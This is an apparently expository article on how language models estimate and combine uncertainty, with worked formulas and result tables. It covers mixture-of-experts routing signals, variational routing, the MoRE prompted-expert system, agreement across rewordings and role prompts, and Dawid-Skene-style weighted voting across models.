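A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces the single feed-forward network in some or all of its layers with many smaller ones, called *routed experts*. A small network called the *router* selects a few experts for each token, such as 2 or 4 out of 64. This lets the model have many more parameters without using all of them at every step. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) reports that every open model in the top 50 on the LMArena text leaderboard used this design at the time.

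Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, describes the choice in three steps. The router first compares the token's vector $u$ with a learned vector for each expert, which produces a list of scores $l=uW_r$. A softmax turns these into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$. The router then keeps the $K$ most probable experts, forming the set $S$, and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum

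$$y=\sum_{i\in S}g_iE_i(u),\qquad g_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in S}p_j},$$

where $E_i(u)$ is the vector that expert $i$ produces. If four experts have probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and the router keeps two, their weights are 0.625 and 0.375. Some models skip the rescaling.

Each routed expert contributes a vector to a sum for one token at one layer, and the router chooses experts again at the next layer and the next token. No expert produces a whole answer, so the experts do not vote on one. A model with 30 such layers that uses 4 experts per layer for each token combines 12,000 of these vectors in a 100-token answer. The logit lens could decode an expert's vector, but the result would be only part of a prediction about the next token.

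Two experts can also produce different vectors without disagreeing about the answer. One might add information about Australia and the other about capital cities, and the model needs both to answer "Canberra". Counting votes makes more sense for specialists created by prompting, because each one writes a complete answer.

### Router spread and expert disagreement

Even without a vote, the router's probabilities might show when a token is difficult. If one expert has nearly all the probability, the choice is clear, and if the probability is spread over many experts, it is not. Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure*, measure the spread with the normalised entropy

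$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\ln p_i.$$

For four experts, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.12, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.92. Equal probabilities give 1.

Their second signal is the disagreement among the outputs of the chosen experts. If $e_i$ is the output of expert $i$ and $\bar e$ is the weighted average output, then, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

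$$D=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}g_i\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert e\rVert^2}},$$

where the denominator is the mean squared length of the outputs. Two experts with equal weights and identical outputs have a disagreement of 0. Outputs of (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 0.5, and opposite outputs of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give 1. The middle case could be a real conflict or two useful contributions about different things, and the formula cannot tell which.

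Averaging both signals over all the tokens gives a score for the whole input. The experts in this study were small *adapters*, extra networks trained while the main model stays unchanged. On average, 4 of the 16 adapters were active per token. The model used more of them when the router's probabilities were spread out or the chosen experts disagreed.

The combined score had an AUROC of 0.668 for telling ordinary inputs from harder or more ambiguous ones, compared with 0.651 for router entropy and 0.640 for the probability of the model's top answer. These figures don't measure how well the score detects wrong answers, since a model may answer an unusual question correctly or a familiar one incorrectly. ECE was no better than with standard methods, at 0.186 compared with about 0.175.

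The leading expert's probability was higher on average when the model was right, which is some direct evidence that it is related to correctness. The paper also proves that this probability is the best possible score for deciding when to answer, but the proof assumes that the chance of being right never falls as the probability rises. A user would mainly want to know whether that assumption holds. A router can assign a high probability to an expert whose contribution leads to a mistake, or similar probabilities to two experts that would contribute the same thing.

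### Bayesian and variational routing

Small differences in the router's scores can decide which experts process a token. Li and Wicker added random noise to the inputs of a Qwen mixture-of-experts model and compared the experts it chose with and without the noise. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the router chooses four experts each time and three are the same, the similarity is 0.6. With the strongest noise they tested, the average similarity was 0.53. Li argues that such errors can build up because every later layer works with the result of an early wrong choice.

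A Bayesian router replaces a single fixed choice of experts with a probability distribution over plausible choices. One approach puts the distribution on the router's weights. Monte Carlo dropout does this by randomly switching off parts of the router over repeated runs, and SWAG fits a bell-shaped distribution to the weights reached during training. Both methods measure the uncertainty of the choice indirectly, by varying the weights.

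Li and Wicker's variational routing puts the distribution directly on the router's scores. *Variational* methods approximate a distribution that is too hard to calculate with a simpler one that a network can learn. Here, a small extra network reads each token and produces an adjustment $\Delta\mu$ to the original scores $l_0$ and a matrix $M$ that controls the random variation:

$$l=l_0+\Delta\mu+M\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

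The full version of $M$ allows the scores of similar experts to rise and fall together. Training rewards good predictions and subtracts a penalty proportional to

$$\tfrac12\bigl(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma+\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2-N-\ln|\Sigma|\bigr),\qquad \Sigma=MM^{\top}.$$

The penalty is zero when the adjustment is zero and the scores are independent, each with a variance of 1. For a single expert with no adjustment, it rises to 0.70 at a variance of 0.1 and to 1.81 at 0.01. The penalty therefore discourages a return to very low variance unless that improves the router's predictions.

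When the model is in use, the router draws many sets of scores, averages the resulting probabilities and then selects the top experts once. Suppose one expert leads another by 2 in the original scores, which gives it a probability of 0.88. If the lead is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the probability is either 0.50 or 0.98, and the average is 0.74. Uncertainty about the scores therefore makes the probabilities more even. A version that needs less computation learns a temperature for each token and samples the experts from the adjusted probabilities, without averaging over many sets of scores.

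The researchers compared these methods on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that require some common sense. The table shows accuracy and ECE for the Granite model, which has 3 billion parameters, and ECE for two other models.

| Router | Granite accuracy | Granite ECE | Qwen ECE | DeepSeek ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 0.252 | 0.127 | 0.168 |
| One fixed temperature | 71.6% | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.146 |
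| SWAG | 73.6% | 0.041 | 0.098 | 0.140 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 73.4% | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.103 |
| Variational, temperature per token | 73.6% | 0.052 | 0.022 | 0.060 |
| Variational, independent scores | 74.2% | 0.026 | 0.028 | 0.067 |
| Variational, correlated scores | 74.0% | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.054 |

For Granite, variational routing with correlated scores lowered ECE from 0.252 to 0.015 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Monte Carlo dropout alone achieved about nine tenths of the variational method's ECE reduction on Granite, and a little over half on Qwen and DeepSeek. The variational router added about 1% to Granite's computation, compared with about 2% for the methods that sample router weights.

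The distribution also provides an uncertainty signal, the total variance of the scores. This variance separated OpenBookQA questions from questions in other datasets with an average AUROC of 0.749, compared with 0.652 for the entropy of the standard router. The AUROC was 0.844 for medical questions and 0.834 for legal questions, but only 0.609 for an easier set of science questions, which were nearly as hard to detect as with the standard router. Like the adapter study, this test measures how well the signal detects unfamiliar questions, not wrong answers.

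The comparison does not include a method that corrects the final answer probabilities without changing the router, such as ordinary temperature scaling. The fixed temperature in the table changes how the model selects experts, whereas ordinary temperature scaling would change only the model's confidence in its answer, without lowering accuracy. It might achieve much of the same reduction in ECE with less effort. ECE also does not measure how well the new probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones. All the tests used multiple-choice questions and models with at most 16 billion parameters, so the benefit for long written answers is unknown.

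## Agreement among specialised prompts

A *prompted expert* is a language model with a prompt that specialises it for one kind of question. Several prompted experts, unlike routed ones, can vote on an answer. *Getting MoRE out of Mixture of Language Model Reasoning Experts* (Si et al., 2023) describes the best-documented case, the Mixture-of-Reasoning-Experts (MoRE) system. The system is now outdated because all of its experts ran on Codex, an OpenAI model from 2021. Its experiments are still useful because they test agreement as a way to choose an answer and to decide whether to give one.

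### Four experts from one model

MoRE's four experts were the same model, Codex, with different prompts, each containing 16 worked examples. The factual expert also received the ten most relevant Wikipedia passages that a search program found. The multihop expert, for questions that combine several facts, was given examples with handwritten reasoning and generated its own reasoning in the same way. The maths expert's examples were school problems with worked solutions. The commonsense expert first generated ten statements related to the question, then answered with those statements in its prompt.

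The researchers tested the experts on 12 datasets, three for each kind of question, using 400 questions per dataset. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference answer exactly. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The *oracle* is a hypothetical selector that picks a right answer whenever at least one expert gives one.

| | Factual | Multihop | Maths | Commonsense | All 12 datasets |
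|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual expert | 48.4 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 47.2 | 38.4 |
| Multihop expert | 38.4 | 32.0 | 61.3 | 57.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths expert | 31.5 | 21.3 | 76.2 | 55.7 | 46.2 |
| Commonsense expert | 37.6 | 26.9 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 40.0 | 24.4 | 53.3 | 56.5 | 43.6 |
| MoRE | 45.5 | 32.5 | 79.7 | 72.9 | 57.6 |
| Oracle | 56.4 | 46.1 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 69.9 |

Each expert did best on its own kind of question and often did badly elsewhere. The factual expert, for example, solved only 32.5% of the maths problems.

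MoRE chooses among the four answers with a *random forest*, a collection of decision trees that each learn from a different random part of the training data and then pool their predictions. The forest learned from 1,200 questions, 100 from each dataset, to predict whether an expert's answer was right. Its inputs, or *features*, were of several kinds:

- which expert gave the answer;
- the question's first word, its length and how many numbers it contained;
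- the answer's length-normalised token probability, its length, and how far it overlapped with the question, the retrieved passages and the written reasoning;
- how many of the four experts gave the same answer, and how many words their outputs shared.

For a new question, the forest scores all four answers. MoRE returns the answer with the highest score, or abstains if that score is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using 100 questions from each dataset.

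### Why counting votes failed

Majority vote was right 43.6% of the time, six points less than the commonsense expert alone. It did slightly worse than choosing one of the four experts at random, which scored 45.3%.

A vote gives the specialist no more weight than the three experts working outside their speciality. Suppose a maths specialist is right 80% of the time, each of the other three is right 30% of the time, their errors are independent, and their wrong answers never match. The right answer wins the vote if at least two experts give it, which happens 57% of the time. Another 36% of the time, exactly one expert is right, so all four answers differ and a random choice among them is right one time in four. The vote is therefore right 66% of the time, well below the specialist's 80%.

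Agreement is still informative in this example. The specialist's answer is certain to be right if at least one other expert gives the same answer, and has a 58% chance of being right if none does. A system that follows the specialist unless two other experts agree on a different answer is right 84% of the time. It does better than the specialist alone because it combines agreement with knowledge of which experts are good at which questions.

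The way the votes were counted may explain why the vote did worse than a random choice of expert. The example doesn't explain it, because its 66% is far above the experts' average of 42.5%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the experts averaged 38% but the vote scored 26.5%. Wrong numbers rarely match, so ties must have been common. If ties went to the factual expert, which came first in the list and solved 11.8% of these problems, the vote would lose accuracy. The count also compared exact strings. Asked where the body mainly absorbs food, two experts answered "small intestines" and the maths expert gave the same answer in a full sentence, which an exact count treats as different.

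MoRE's 57.6% was slightly above the 56.8% from always using the specialist for the question's type, even though MoRE was not given the type. A forest that chose an expert from the question alone, without seeing the answers, scored only 50.2%, though it needed one expert's answer per question instead of four. Codex scored 51.4% when it was used to choose among the four answers, with 14 examples of good choices in its prompt.

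MoRE has one advantage in the comparison with majority vote, which is that it uses labelled questions and the vote doesn't. The forest's training questions also came from the same 12 datasets as its test questions, so it may have learned to recognise a dataset by its style, and its accuracy could be lower on unfamiliar kinds of question. But the selector has worked with other components. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) re-ran it on nine small models in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, and it scored 74.6%, compared with 63.0% for majority vote.

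### Agreement as a reason to abstain

On about 30% of the questions, none of MoRE's experts had the right answer, so the best the system could do was abstain. Si and colleagues compared three scores for deciding when to abstain. One was the token probability of the chosen answer, and the other two came from random forests, one without the agreement features and one with them. MoRE had already chosen the answers, so accuracy was the same with all three scores, and only the order in which the system would withhold answers differed.

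| Score used to abstain | Area under the risk-coverage curve | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Effective reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 34.8 | 32.4 | 12.4 | 17.5 |
| Forest without agreement | 36.0 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 22.9 |
| Forest with agreement | 28.3 | 45.9 | 34.3 | 33.4 |

All figures are percentages averaged over the 12 datasets. Higher is better in every column except area, where lower is better. *Effective reliability* is the average score when a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1.

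Abstaining at random would give an area of 42.4, MoRE's overall error rate. Token probability improves on this by 7.6 points and the full forest by 14.1. At 90% accuracy, agreement lets the system answer about a third of the questions instead of an eighth. A system that never abstained would have an effective reliability of 57.6 − 42.4 = 15.2, so token probability, at 17.5, is only 2.3 points better.

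Oddly, the forest without agreement has a worse area than token probability, which was one of its inputs, though its effective reliability is better. This may be because the forest learned which kinds of question the system tends to get wrong. That helps when one threshold is used for all the datasets, but it does little to order the answers within a single dataset, which is what the area measures.

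The ablation isolates what agreement adds to abstention in this system. It doesn't show how much agreement contributed to choosing the answers, because the same full forest chose them in every row. It also doesn't show that the specialised prompts were necessary, because the study didn't compare them with four samples from one prompt, which would also have produced an agreement score.

### Showing the experts to people

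Agreement might also help a person decide whether to trust an answer. Si and colleagues recruited 20 annotators, who each judged whether MoRE's answers to 20 questions were right. Half saw only the question and the final answer. The others also saw the four experts' answers with the forest's scores, and a short description of each expert's speciality.

| | Final answer only | With the experts' answers |
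|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 57.0% | 67.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 75.0% | 89.4% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 36.8% | 43.8% |
| Confidence in correct judgments | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Confidence in mistaken judgments | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Minutes for 20 questions | 15.0 | 13.2 |

The extra information made people more accurate and slightly faster. Most of the improvement came from accepting right answers, and people who saw the experts still accepted 56% of the wrong ones. They also became more confident whether or not they were correct. Their confidence was hardly a better guide to their accuracy, because the gap between their confidence in correct and mistaken judgments rose only from 0.10 to 0.11. With ten people in each group, a few unusually careful annotators could account for part of the difference.

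One question asked which documentary was filmed first, *Almost Sunrise* or *Hail! Hail! Rock 'n' Roll*. The experts answered as follows:

| Expert | Answer | Forest's score |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | *Almost Sunrise* | 0.45 |
| Multihop | *Hail! Hail! Rock 'n' Roll* | 0.61 |
| Maths | *Almost Sunrise* | 0.35 |
| Commonsense | *Almost Sunrise* | 0.38 |

The multihop expert was right. The question requires finding two dates and comparing them, and only that expert's prompt was meant for this kind of task. The annotator mistook the question for a simple one, so they discounted the multihop expert and accepted *Almost Sunrise*, explaining, "Don't expect multihop to get simple answers right, all others answer the same."

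Three matching answers were weak evidence here because there were only two films to choose from. If four experts guessed independently, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time. MoRE abstained, which avoided the error. However, the published example lists *Almost Sunrise* as the selected answer, even though by the paper's rule MoRE should have selected the highest-scoring answer, which was the right one.

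People sometimes did better than the forest. Another question asked when the celestial body at the focus of Kepler's laws was discovered to be the centre of the solar system. Two experts answered "17th century", and MoRE accepted this wrong answer. The annotator rejected it, suspecting that the system had based its answer on Kepler's name instead of the date of the discovery about the sun. On the study's questions, people who saw the experts' outputs had an effective reliability of 19.5, compared with 11.3 for the forest and 9.5 for people who saw only the answer.

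### Agreement across rewordings

A simpler approach is to ask one model the same question in different words. If the answer changes with the wording, it is probably less reliable. *Strength in Numbers* (Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze, 2023) tested this on ten multiple-choice datasets with three early models, T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3. Agreement across prompts was better calibrated than the log-probability of the answer to a single prompt.

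*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) uses five paraphrased templates for each fact and compares three ways to turn the answers into a score: the share of templates that give the chosen answer, that answer's average probability across all five, and a score based on entropy. If three templates favour "Vienna" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the other two give it 0.1 and 0.2, the share is 0.6 and the average is 0.54. With five templates, the share can only be a multiple of 0.2, while the average also reflects how close each decision was.

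Rewording a question can itself cause errors. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) had small Llama 2 and Mistral models reword each multiple-choice question ten times and answer each version at temperature zero, so that only the wording could change the answer. The most common answer became the prediction, and its share of the answers became the confidence. On hard science questions, Mistral-7B's token probabilities for the original wording had an AUROC of 0.74 and an ECE of 0.25. Agreement across longer, more detailed versions of the questions had an AUROC of 0.85 and an ECE of 0.13, but accuracy fell from 74% to 60%.

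Rewording gave a higher AUROC than token probabilities in all nine of the study's pairings of model and dataset, but a better Brier score in only two. Some of the gain in AUROC may come from errors that the rewordings introduced, since an answer that changes with the wording has low agreement and is easy to flag. Yang, Chen and Pitas suggest that some rewordings destroyed the question's meaning.

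A system can avoid this loss of accuracy by keeping the answer to the original question and using the rewordings only to score it. An example from *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters which answer the score applies to. Qwen3-8B was given seven versions of each competition maths problem, with changes such as a different order of premises, a table of options or a Chinese translation. On an easy algebra problem, the model chose D for the original, but all seven versions led to B, the right answer. Scoring D by the agreement among the versions would have presented a wrong answer as certain. Returning B would have corrected the mistake.

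On a harder problem about complex numbers, the original answer, E, was right. The seven versions produced two Es, three As and two replies without a usable answer. Bao and colleagues measure agreement as the share of pairs that match,

$$\frac{\binom{2}{2}+\binom{3}{2}}{\binom{7}{2}}=\frac{1+3}{21}\approx 0.19.$$

The low score correctly signals a difficult problem, but a vote among the versions would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

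Their main finding is that the versions disagree more on harder problems. On two sets of 500 maths problems, disagreement had average rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.53 with the share of other models that failed the problem, compared with 0.51 on both sets for the semantic entropy of repeated samples. Changing the wording therefore seems to reveal difficulty at least as well as resampling does, although the difference is small and comes from only four models. The correlation persisted on problems that the model itself had answered correctly, so disagreement can track how hard a question is for other models without showing that this model's answer is wrong.

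### Role prompts on newer models

*DiscoUQ* (Jiang, 2026) is the closest recent parallel to MoRE. It used five prompts to give Qwen3.5-27B different roles, including a devil's advocate, a systematic verifier and an intuitive responder. Each role answered 2,750 yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions from four datasets. The share of roles that gave the majority answer had an average AUROC of 0.770 and an ECE of 0.084. The AUROC was 0.647 on the yes-or-no questions and about 0.80 to 0.84 on the others, which fits the earlier point that agreement is a weaker signal of correctness when there are fewer possible answers.

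Jiang then used the share as one feature in a trained classifier, as Si and colleagues had done. When the roles disagreed, the model read their reasoning and rated such things as how much evidence the two sides shared, how strong the minority's argument was and how certain the majority sounded. With these ratings, AUROC rose to 0.802 and ECE fell to 0.036. A system could answer 66% of MMLU exam questions at 95% accuracy, up from 40% with the share alone.

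The improvement in calibration probably comes more from the labelled training questions than from the ratings. A second classifier, which measured how similar the written reasoning was instead of rating it, had almost the same AUROC as the plain share, 0.773, but lowered ECE to 0.040. The ratings therefore mainly add the three-point gain in AUROC. This gain held up on average when Jiang trained the classifier on three datasets and tested it on the fourth. MoRE's forest was not tested for transfer in this way.

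The ratings help least where errors are hardest to notice. The roles were unanimous on 41% of the questions, which left the classifier little disagreement to analyse. On unanimous yes-or-no questions, its AUROC was 0.59. On an easier science dataset, where accuracy was about 96%, the classifier's AUROC was 0.766, lower than the plain share's 0.796.

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tested whether mixing different prompts improves accuracy more than repeatedly sampling one prompt, using gpt-oss-120b on 50 olympiad-level maths problems. With eight samples from one prompt, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. It solved 40, 40 and 38 problems with three different mixtures of that prompt and three others, which told it to try small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first. With each of those three prompts alone,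 it solved 37, 39 and 36, all below the original prompt's average.

The mixtures brought no detectable gain, though single runs on 50 problems could easily miss a gain of one problem. Nitarach's explanation is that random sampling had already made the attempts' errors independent. The evidence offered for this does not support it. For a problem on which $v$ of $N$ attempts are right, with $\hat p=v/N$, the paper estimates their correlation as

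$$\hat\rho=\frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)}-\hat p^{2}}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}=-\frac{1}{N-1}.$$

The second equality holds whatever $v$ is, as long as some attempts are right and some are wrong. The formula therefore gives −0.14 for eight attempts and −0.07 for sixteen, the values the paper reports, whether or not the errors coincide. The scores do show that a weaker prompt lowers performance, and a mixture has to make up for that loss before it gains anything.

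Roles also cannot supply evidence that the model lacks. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave GPT-5.5 Chat the roles of skeptic, advocate and domain expert and had them judge whether a text supported a claim. All three read the same text, and their errors were strongly correlated, especially those of the advocate and the domain expert. Rewriting the role prompts helped little, since 49 of 120 test items remained wrong under every set of prompts. The roles' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether their verdicts were correct, with an AUROC of 0.61 after they had read each other's arguments. The task had only two possible verdicts, so these figures may not apply to open questions.

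Running the same role repeatedly can still help indicate whether its answer is correct. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) reports an experiment with 31 personas on three open models, in which each persona judged every item ten times. How often a persona repeated its answer correlated with accuracy at 0.53, compared with 0.10 for stated confidence. This supports repeated sampling over asking the model how sure it is, but it doesn't show that the personas were needed.

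The evidence that roles help a system abstain is mixed. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites a study in which feedback from other models improved weaker models' decisions about when to abstain more than feedback from the same model in another persona did. For the strongest model in that study, feedback from the same model in another persona helped more.

None of these studies repeats MoRE's abstention ablation on a current frontier model, so the size of the benefit there is unknown, and it may well be smaller. Codex needed separate prompts to search for facts or reason step by step, whereas a current model can often do both from one prompt, which leaves less for specialised prompts to add. They are most likely to help when they bring in different evidence, as MoRE's factual expert did with its Wikipedia passages. A fair test would compare such prompts with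 an equal number of samples from the best single prompt, and measure abstention as well as accuracy.

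## Weighing the answers of several models without labels

MoRE used 1,200 questions with known answers to train a random forest to choose which expert to trust. Many systems have plenty of questions but no known answers. If the models' errors are independent, the pattern of agreement among them can still show which models are more reliable.

### How agreement reveals reliability

Suppose three models answer a large set of questions with two options each. Model A is right 90% of the time, models B and C are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A agrees with B on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the questions, and with C equally often. B and C agree on only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Someone who doesn't know any of the correct answers can therefore still pick out A from the agreement rates.

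These rates are enough to calculate the accuracies. If model $i$ has accuracy $\pi_i$ and $s_i=2\pi_i-1$, models $i$ and $j$ agree on a share $(1+s_is_j)/2$ of the questions. Here $s_As_B$ and $s_As_C$ are both 0.16 and $s_Bs_C$ is 0.04, so

$$s_A^2=\frac{0.16\times 0.16}{0.04}=0.64,$$

which gives $s_A=0.8$ and an accuracy of 0.9.

The value $s_A=-0.8$ fits equally well. Models with accuracies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 would produce the same agreement rates, so with two options we have to assume that the models are better than chance. Rozza and colleagues proved that this ambiguity disappears with three or more options, as long as at least three models differ from chance. The proof assumes that errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong options.

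Independence is the more fragile assumption. If C copied B, the two would agree on every question, and each would still agree with A on 58%. The same calculation would then give accuracies of 100% for B and C and 58% for A, which reverses the true order.

### The Dawid-Skene model

The standard method for this problem comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true response. Their full model gives each observer a separate error rate for every combination of true and reported answer. The version that Rozza and colleagues apply to language models gives each model $e$ a single reliability $\pi_e$. If the true answer is $z$ and there are $m$ wrong candidates, the model's answer $a_e$ follows

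$$\Pr(a_e=v\mid z)=\begin{cases}\pi_e & \text{if } v=z,\\[2pt] (1-\pi_e)/m & \text{if } v\neq z.\end{cases}$$

We don't know the true answers or the models' reliabilities, but if we knew either, we could easily estimate the other. The *expectation-maximisation* (EM) algorithm starts by guessing the reliabilities, then alternates between two steps.

The first step holds the reliabilities fixed and calculates the probability $\gamma_q(v)$ that candidate $v$ is the right answer to question $q$:

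$$\gamma_q(v)=\frac{\prod_e \Pr(a_{e,q}\mid z=v)}{\sum_u\prod_e \Pr(a_{e,q}\mid z=u)}.$$

The second step holds these probabilities fixed and sets each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave:

$$\pi_e=\frac{1}{|Q_e|}\sum_{q\in Q_e}\gamma_q(a_{e,q}),$$

where $Q_e$ is the set of questions that the model answered. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the algorithm starts by giving all three a reliability of 0.8. An answer that all three give then has a probability of 0.98, and one that two of them give has a probability of 0.80. A is in the minority less often than B or C, so after one round its reliability is 0.75 and theirs is 0.72. Later rounds approach 0.9 and 0.6 gradually. Dawid and Skene called the algorithm "slow but sure", although it can also settle on a solution that is not the best one.

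Once the reliabilities are known, the first step amounts to a weighted vote. Taking logarithms shows that each model adds

$$w_e=\ln\frac{\pi_e\,m}{1-\pi_e}$$

to the total for its answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, proved that no other way of combining the answers is more accurate on average if the errors are independent and the options appear in random order. When all the models are equally reliable, the rule reduces to a majority vote.

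Suppose A gives one answer and both B and C give the other. A's weight is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. B and C each have a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, for a total of 0.81. A wins by 1.39, which corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so its answer is right with probability 0.8. The complete set of cases is:

| Who gives A's answer | Share of questions | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 34% | 0.95 |
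| A and one other | 48% | 0.90 |
| A alone | 18% | 0.80 |

The weighted vote always returns A's answer here, so B and C don't improve accuracy. Their agreement still helps with confidence, because it separates the answers that are right 95% of the time from those that are right 80% of the time. Ai and colleagues prove that the combination is strictly more accurate than any individual model unless one model's weight is at least the sum of the others' weights, as A's is.

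The number of options can change the result. With four options, A alone still beats B and C, but its answer has only a 0.55 probability of being right. With five, the two sides tie, and with ten, B and C win, because a match is stronger evidence when there are more wrong answers to choose from.

### A test on nine small models

In October 2026, Rozza and colleagues tested this method, which they call a jury, on nine models with at most 3 billion parameters. The 1,560 questions covered school science, everyday situations, six academic subjects and school maths, and all but the 120 maths problems were multiple-choice. For each of ten random splits of the questions, the jury estimated the reliabilities from unlabelled answers to one half and then answered the other half.

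They also drew eight samples from each model and divided its weight among its answers. If five samples give B and three give D, B receives five eighths of the model's weight and D receives three eighths.

| Method | Uses correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | 63.0% |
| Eight samples per model, equal weights | No | 71.4% |
| Jury, one answer per model | No | 72.3% |
| MoRE's random forest, one answer per model | Yes | 74.6% |
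| Best single model | To identify it | 75.0% |
| Jury's rule with reliabilities from labels, eight samples | Yes | 76.2% |
| MoRE's random forest, eight samples | Yes | 76.4% |
| Jury, eight samples | No | 76.9% |

Keeping the minority samples raised accuracy by 8.4 points over a majority vote, and weighting the models added another 5.5. The first gain did not come from drawing more samples. An equal vote that used only the most common answer from each model's eight samples scored just 63.1%.

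The weights matter most when the right answer is in the minority. On a third of the questions, at least one model's main answer was right but didn't win the vote outright. Majority vote was right on 6% of these and the jury on 55%.

Labels gave no clear advantage. The jury's lead of 0.6 points over the same rule with labelled reliabilities could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 2.0 when the researchers also resample the questions and refit both methods. Its lead over MoRE's forest with eight samples is equally uncertain. The forest made equally good use of the extra samples, but it needed answer keys for about 780 questions.

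The gain over the best single model comes mostly from the maths problems, where the jury scored 20 points higher. Qwen2.5-3B, the best model overall, was weak at maths, while OLMo-2-1B was the best at maths and poor at nearly everything else. On the two largest question sets, the jury and the best single model scored almost the same. Someone with enough labels to pick the best model for each question set would have scored 76.3%.

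Labels may help more when a method learns more than one number per model. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) used about 3,200 labelled questions to train a network that compares the answers of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Its inputs included the similarity of the answers, the quality of their reasoning and each model's past accuracy on the same kind of question. The network scored 4.6 points above the best single model and 8.1 above a majority vote.

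### Good choices with bad confidence

The jury's average confidence in its answers was 0.991, but only 76.9% of them were right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.223. A method can therefore choose well among answers while greatly overstating the probability that its choice is correct.

One cause is that the jury counts a model's eight samples as eight independent pieces of evidence. If A, B and C each repeated its answer in all eight samples, the odds in favour of A's answer would rise from 4 to 1 to $4^8$ to 1, or 65,536 to 1. Its probability would rise from 0.8 to 0.99998, but the jury's choice would stay the same, because multiplying every total by eight doesn't change which is largest.

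When Rozza and colleagues counted each model's samples as a single piece of evidence, accuracy stayed almost the same, at 76.7%, and average confidence fell to 0.917. Much of the overconfidence remained, partly because the models gave the same wrong answer more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Recalibration on labelled questions could correct the confidence estimates.

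Giving the samples less weight caused accuracy to collapse to an average of 16% in 58 of the 84 three-model groups that can be drawn from the nine models. In those groups, EM had settled on an explanation in which every model was usually wrong, so all the weights became negative and the answer with the least support won. The full weighting avoided this collapse in every group when EM started from its default guess. The collapse can be detected without labels by checking how often the weighted vote matches the models' most common answer. On average, it matched on only 17% of questions in the collapsed groups, compared with 67% in the others.

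### Second-order agreement

Ai and colleagues call a model's accuracy first-order information. They call the relation between two models' answers second-order information, such as how often model $i$ chooses option $s$ when model $j$ chooses option $t$. A system can estimate this frequency from unlabelled questions alone.

Their method adapts the *surprisingly popular* rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017 for human crowds. That rule picks the answer that is more common than people expected it to be, which can rescue a right answer known only to a minority. Ai and colleagues proved that on average it separates the right answer from the rest less well than a plain vote when models err independently and do at least as well as chance. They therefore reversed part of it. Their *inverse surprising popularity* scores each option by its votes minus the votes one would expect if every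 other model had answered differently:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(s)=\sum_i\mathbb{1}\{a_i=s\}-\sum_i\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{a\ne a_j}\Pr(A_i=s\mid A_j=a),$$

where $N$ is the number of models and $K$ the number of options.

In one of their examples, two models are always right and two guess between two options. A quarter of the time, both guessers pick the wrong option and the vote splits two against two. The accurate models always agree, while the guessers match only by chance. If either accurate model had chosen the wrong option, the other would have been expected to choose it too. The formula therefore subtracts more from the wrong option, which scores −0.33 against +0.33 for the right one. The method is right every time in this example, while a vote with random tie-breaking is right seven times in eight.

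Ai and colleagues also used second-order information to estimate each model's accuracy, which the log-odds weights require. OW-L finds the accuracies that best reproduce the observed agreement rates. OW-I treats the answers chosen by inverse surprising popularity as correct and counts how often each model matches them. The table shows results for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. OW-L and OW-I scored the same on all three tests. The UltraFeedback task is to predict which of two replies people prefer, and the ARMMAN task is to predict which mothers will drop out of a telephone health programme.

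| Test | Majority vote | Inverse surprising popularity | OW-L and OW-I | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU exam questions | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
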